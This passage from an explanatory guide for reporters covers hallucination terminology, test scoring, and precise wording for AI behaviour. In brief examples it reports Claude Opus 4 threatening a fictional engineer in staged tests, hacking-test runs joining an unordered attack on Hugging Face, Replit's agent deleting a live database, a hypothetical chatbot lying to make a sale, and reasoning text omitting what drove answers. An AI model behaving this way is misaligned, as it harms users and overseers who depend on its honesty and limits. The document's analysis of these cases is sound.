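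In practice, the usual tests discourage this. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than an admission of ignorance earns. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess that has probability p of being right then earns on average

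p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that would be right more than nine times in ten.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), written for general readers, gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini scored slightly higher by the usual method, which counts only right answers. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and left 1% unanswered, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

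Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. The comparison makes the effect of the scoring easy to understand. It fits less well when a model answers a customer, because there is no longer a mark to gain by bluffing. By then, training has already made confident guesses more probable.

### "Hallucination" and its rivals

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls it a category mistake to use the word for a model's errors. Sinha adds that a model produces true and invented statements by "the exact same operation", so the word wrongly suggests that the model normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse. Kalai and colleagues agree that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perception but keep the word.

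The objection about perception is right, and so is Sinha's point that the same layers and the same random draw produce both kinds of statement. But the vectors in those layers can differ between the two. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that, for the most persistent errors, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output. Bender and Inie's claim that there is no fundamental difference on the system side is therefore too strong, at least for some errors.

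Ibrahim and Cheng object that "hallucination" hides the mechanism, and that people apply it to output they don't find useful, whether or not it is correct. Some people may use it that way, but an invented court case in a legal brief is false whether or not the reader finds it useful. The bigger problem for research is that researchers don't agree on what the word means. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from statements of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", but only four had done so in their own work.

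"Confabulation" is a popular alternative to "hallucination". Psychiatrists use it for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive anyone, so it doesn't imply perception. *Confabulation* (2024) also describes it as more sensitive towards people with mental illness, but notes that both words are human analogies from psychiatry.

Researchers have given "confabulation" two nearly opposite definitions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for a false answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random draw. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for a confident false answer that can't be corrected by rewording the question or changing the sampling settings. They would call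 the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the ark. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

Their distinction can help users decide how to fix an error. If some rewording produces the right answer, a user may be able to fix the error easily. If none does, fixing it probably requires new information or more training. About ten rewordings are enough for a fairly stable result. But under this definition, a lucky guess is also a correction. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses include a right one 99.9% of the time, so the test works better for questions with many possible answers.

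In an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 40% of researchers chose "fabrication", and *AI Hallucinations* (2024) favours "fact fabrication". The word can imply intent, because people who fabricate evidence usually mean to deceive. HITRUST, a security standards organisation, quotes the American standards institute NIST as noting complaints that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" make the software sound human.

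The United Nations University (UNU) calls a hallucination a "prediction error", a technical-sounding but misleading term. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, the best prediction is a probability of 1/365 for each date. A model could make exactly that prediction, without error, and the software would still draw a false date 364 times in 365, because it produces a single date when the probabilities favour none.

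Plainer terms avoid these problems. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends "inaccurate information", "factual error" or "incorrect assertion". It also allows "false positive", but that would confuse people because it normally means a test result that reports something as present when it is absent. "False statement" is probably the best general term because it doesn't imply a cause, and a reporter seldom knows the cause. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 also gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. That error probably has a different cause from the birthday errors, since the tokenizer cuts the word into pieces such as "EEP" and the model never receives the separate letters.

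A specific description, such as "The brief cited a court case that does not exist," is often better still. If a summary adds a claim that isn't in the original document, a reporter should write exactly that, because the claim may be true.

### Naming the right subject

A better noun or verb helps little if the sentence has the wrong subject. "The AI" can refer to at least five things, and the six cases include confusions between almost every pair of them.

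| Subject | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters, or a named model version | For what training fixed, which is the same for every user of that version | "Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths." |
| One run | For a single output or decision | "One run posted the word GO." |
| The agent, meaning the model and its software | For actions outside the text | "Replit's agent deleted the database." |
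| The character | For feelings and opinions that the text expresses | "The assistant in the transcript expresses regret." |
| The company | For design, permissions, supervision and promises | "OpenAI ran the test without its usual monitoring." |

Asking what would have to change to prevent a failure from happening again can help a writer choose the subject of the sentence that describes it. More than one subject can be right. After its agent deleted a live database, Replit announced that it would keep development databases separate from live ones. That changes the software around the model but not the model's parameters, so the report needs to say both "the agent deleted the live database" and "Replit gave its agent access to it".

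The word "model" on its own causes the most confusion, because it can mean the parameters or a single run. The sentence "The model refused to join the attack on Hugging Face" is true of some runs but false of hundreds of others. A writer can specify which run they mean, or write "in some runs, the model refused".

The character is the subject that reporters most often leave out. A report about a deleted file doesn't need it, but when a chatbot's text expresses fear or remorse, a writer can attribute the emotion to "the character" instead of to the software or the company. In a news story, "Grok's reply expressed regret" also avoids attributing the emotion to either one, and does so in ordinary English.

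### Matching the verb to the evidence

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a phone is waterproof when it isn't. The transcript alone supports "the chatbot gave a false answer". "The chatbot lied" is a stronger claim, and supporting it would take further evidence, gathered in stages.

The next stage is to repeat the question. Suppose the chatbot gives the false answer in 60% of runs when its instructions reward sales and in 5% when they don't. A reporter could then write that it gives the false answer more often when its instructions reward sales. This claim compares behaviour under two conditions, so it needs both rates. Ibrahim and Cheng warn that researchers often present deception in a particular context as a trait of the whole model, so the reporter should state the condition.

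Measurements inside the model could provide more evidence. Researchers might find that the layers represent the phone as not waterproof in the same runs that produce the false answer, and that suppressing whatever represents the sales reward restores the true answer. "Lied" would then be fair in the functional sense, because the system had the right answer and produced a false one to bring about a sale. It would still be unclear whether the system meant to deceive as a person does.

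The evidence for the six reported words varies widely. "Planned" has the best evidence from inside a model, though only from a small model and a few dozen poems. "Blackmailed" rests on hundreds of runs, which establish how often the threat appears under certain prompts but leave the motive uncertain. For "thinking", comparisons with and without intermediate text show that the text improves answers, and the hint experiments show that it often omits what determined them. "Went rogue" is accurate in that the agents exceeded their instructions, but the logs contain no evidence that they had a will of their own. "Apologised" rests on only a handful of outputs, and their content depended largely on what the user had requested.

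"Reasoned" is different because a single success can settle a claim about ability. OpenAI's agents had to prove the Navier–Stokes result only once to show that such a system "can" do it. A writer needs a rate to say "usually" and an experiment that changes the supposed cause to say "because".

### Details that let others check

Any report of a model's behaviour should give the model version, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the number of runs and how many of them produced the result. Kalai and colleagues give most of this for the birthday example in one sentence and a footnote. They print the exact prompt and all three answers, and say they used DeepSeek-V3 through the company's app on May 11, 2025. For a second example, about the title of Kalai's dissertation, they also say that none of the three models searched the web. The failure would mean something quite different if they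 had. They don't give the temperature, which users of an app generally can't see or set. A report can then say "at the app's default settings".

The date matters because companies change models without renaming them. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it tested the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. It also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly. So readers need to know how the testers chose the prompts as well as what the prompts were.

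When repeated runs differ, it is better to count results than to compare wording, because comparing wording can make a model seem less consistent than it is. Across the sampling settings that Kim and colleagues tried, Llama models gave identically worded responses 34% of the time, but the researchers' verdict on the answer stayed the same 85% of the time.

Ten runs are too few to show that a chatbot rarely fails. Even if it passes all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, because a system that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing ten in a row. For larger numbers of runs without a failure, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

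Not all of this belongs in a news story. "In three attempts in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates" includes the version, the date, the number of runs and the result in 12 words. The prompt and the settings can go in a linked note.

### Six sentences rewritten

The first sentence in the table comes from OpenAI's introduction to SimpleQA, where the company describes how its o1 models did on the test. The others come from the coverage and announcements in the earlier cases.

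| Reported wording | Rewrite | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models "designed to spend more time thinking" more often "choose to 'not attempt' questions" | "The o1 models, which produce intermediate text first, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o did." | Readers can check it by counting blank answers | It drops OpenAI's suggestion that the models may recognise what they don't know |
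| MacRumors: models rely on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning capabilities" | "DeepSeek's R1 listed all 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle correctly in 18% of attempts, without running a program." | It replaces a mechanism that nobody had measured with a result | It doesn't answer the general question of whether models reason |
| Anthropic: "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" | "Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme in some of the couplets that Anthropic examined." | It names the version and no longer implies that this always happens | It is less striking, and "some" is vague |
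| Newsweek: "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls" | "Grok produced an apology because a user asked for one. xAI did not apologise." | It separates the chatbot's text from the company's position | It takes two sentences, and the reporter has to find the user's request |
| Ynetnews: "Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators" | "Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of a test that left it two options." | It shows that the test was staged and restricted | It omits that nobody had told the model to threaten him |
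| CBS News: a model "went rogue" and hacked a company "on its own" | "During an OpenAI hacking test, about 700 runs joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered." | It names the company and still conveys that the attack was unplanned | It leaves out the reduced safeguards, and "runs" needs explaining |

Two of the rewrites keep a strong human verb, "planned" and "threatened", and change the words around it. The Grok sentence needs the most repair, because its original subject led readers to the wrong party. The puzzle sentence loses the most in rewriting. It will irritate someone who wants to know whether models reason, though they would learn more from several such results together than from a "yes" or "no".

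### When mechanical wording says too little

A human word is clearest when the evidence supports its functional sense, readers are unlikely to infer a feeling from it, and the mechanical version is longer or vaguer. "Claude planned the rhyme" meets all three conditions. The mechanical version, "features for a possible final word were active at the line break and influenced the intervening tokens", is more exact, but only people who already know the experiment will understand it. "Refused", "searched" and "checked the proof" are usually safe too.

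Mechanical wording is uninformative when it is equally true of everything a model does. "The system generated probable tokens" describes a correct proof, a wrong birthday and a threat to an engineer, so a reader can't use it to learn which of these happened or to predict what the model will do next. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about the word "autocomplete". In their analysis, false statements arise from fitting a model to the whole distribution of language, and producing one word at a time matters no more, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

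A modest name can also be wrong. McDermott joked that if people had called mechanical translation "word-by-word text manipulation", its researchers might still be getting government money, since nobody would have expected so much of them. That phrase would misdescribe how a current language model translates, because attention draws on the whole passage at every word.

Understatement can also hide important facts. "The model's output included a command that the application executed" is true of the Replit incident, but a manager skimming a report might miss that the customer's live data was gone. "The agent deleted the database" puts that fact first, and the writer can explain in the next sentence who gave the agent permission.

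Words for feelings need more caution, and Bender and Inie offer no replacements for them because they hold that computers have no emotional states to describe. A writer can often give a rate instead, changing "struggles with long division" to "gets long division wrong in 40% of attempts". A measured pattern inside a model, such as the direction that Anthropic's researchers associate with despair, is harder to describe. The researchers need some name for it, but the doubtful label "pain" in Ferrara's experiments suggests how easily such a name can be wrong. Following McDermott's advice almost literally, a laboratory can give the direction a number until it has tested what the direction does. A newspaper can write "an internal pattern that Anthropic associates with despair".
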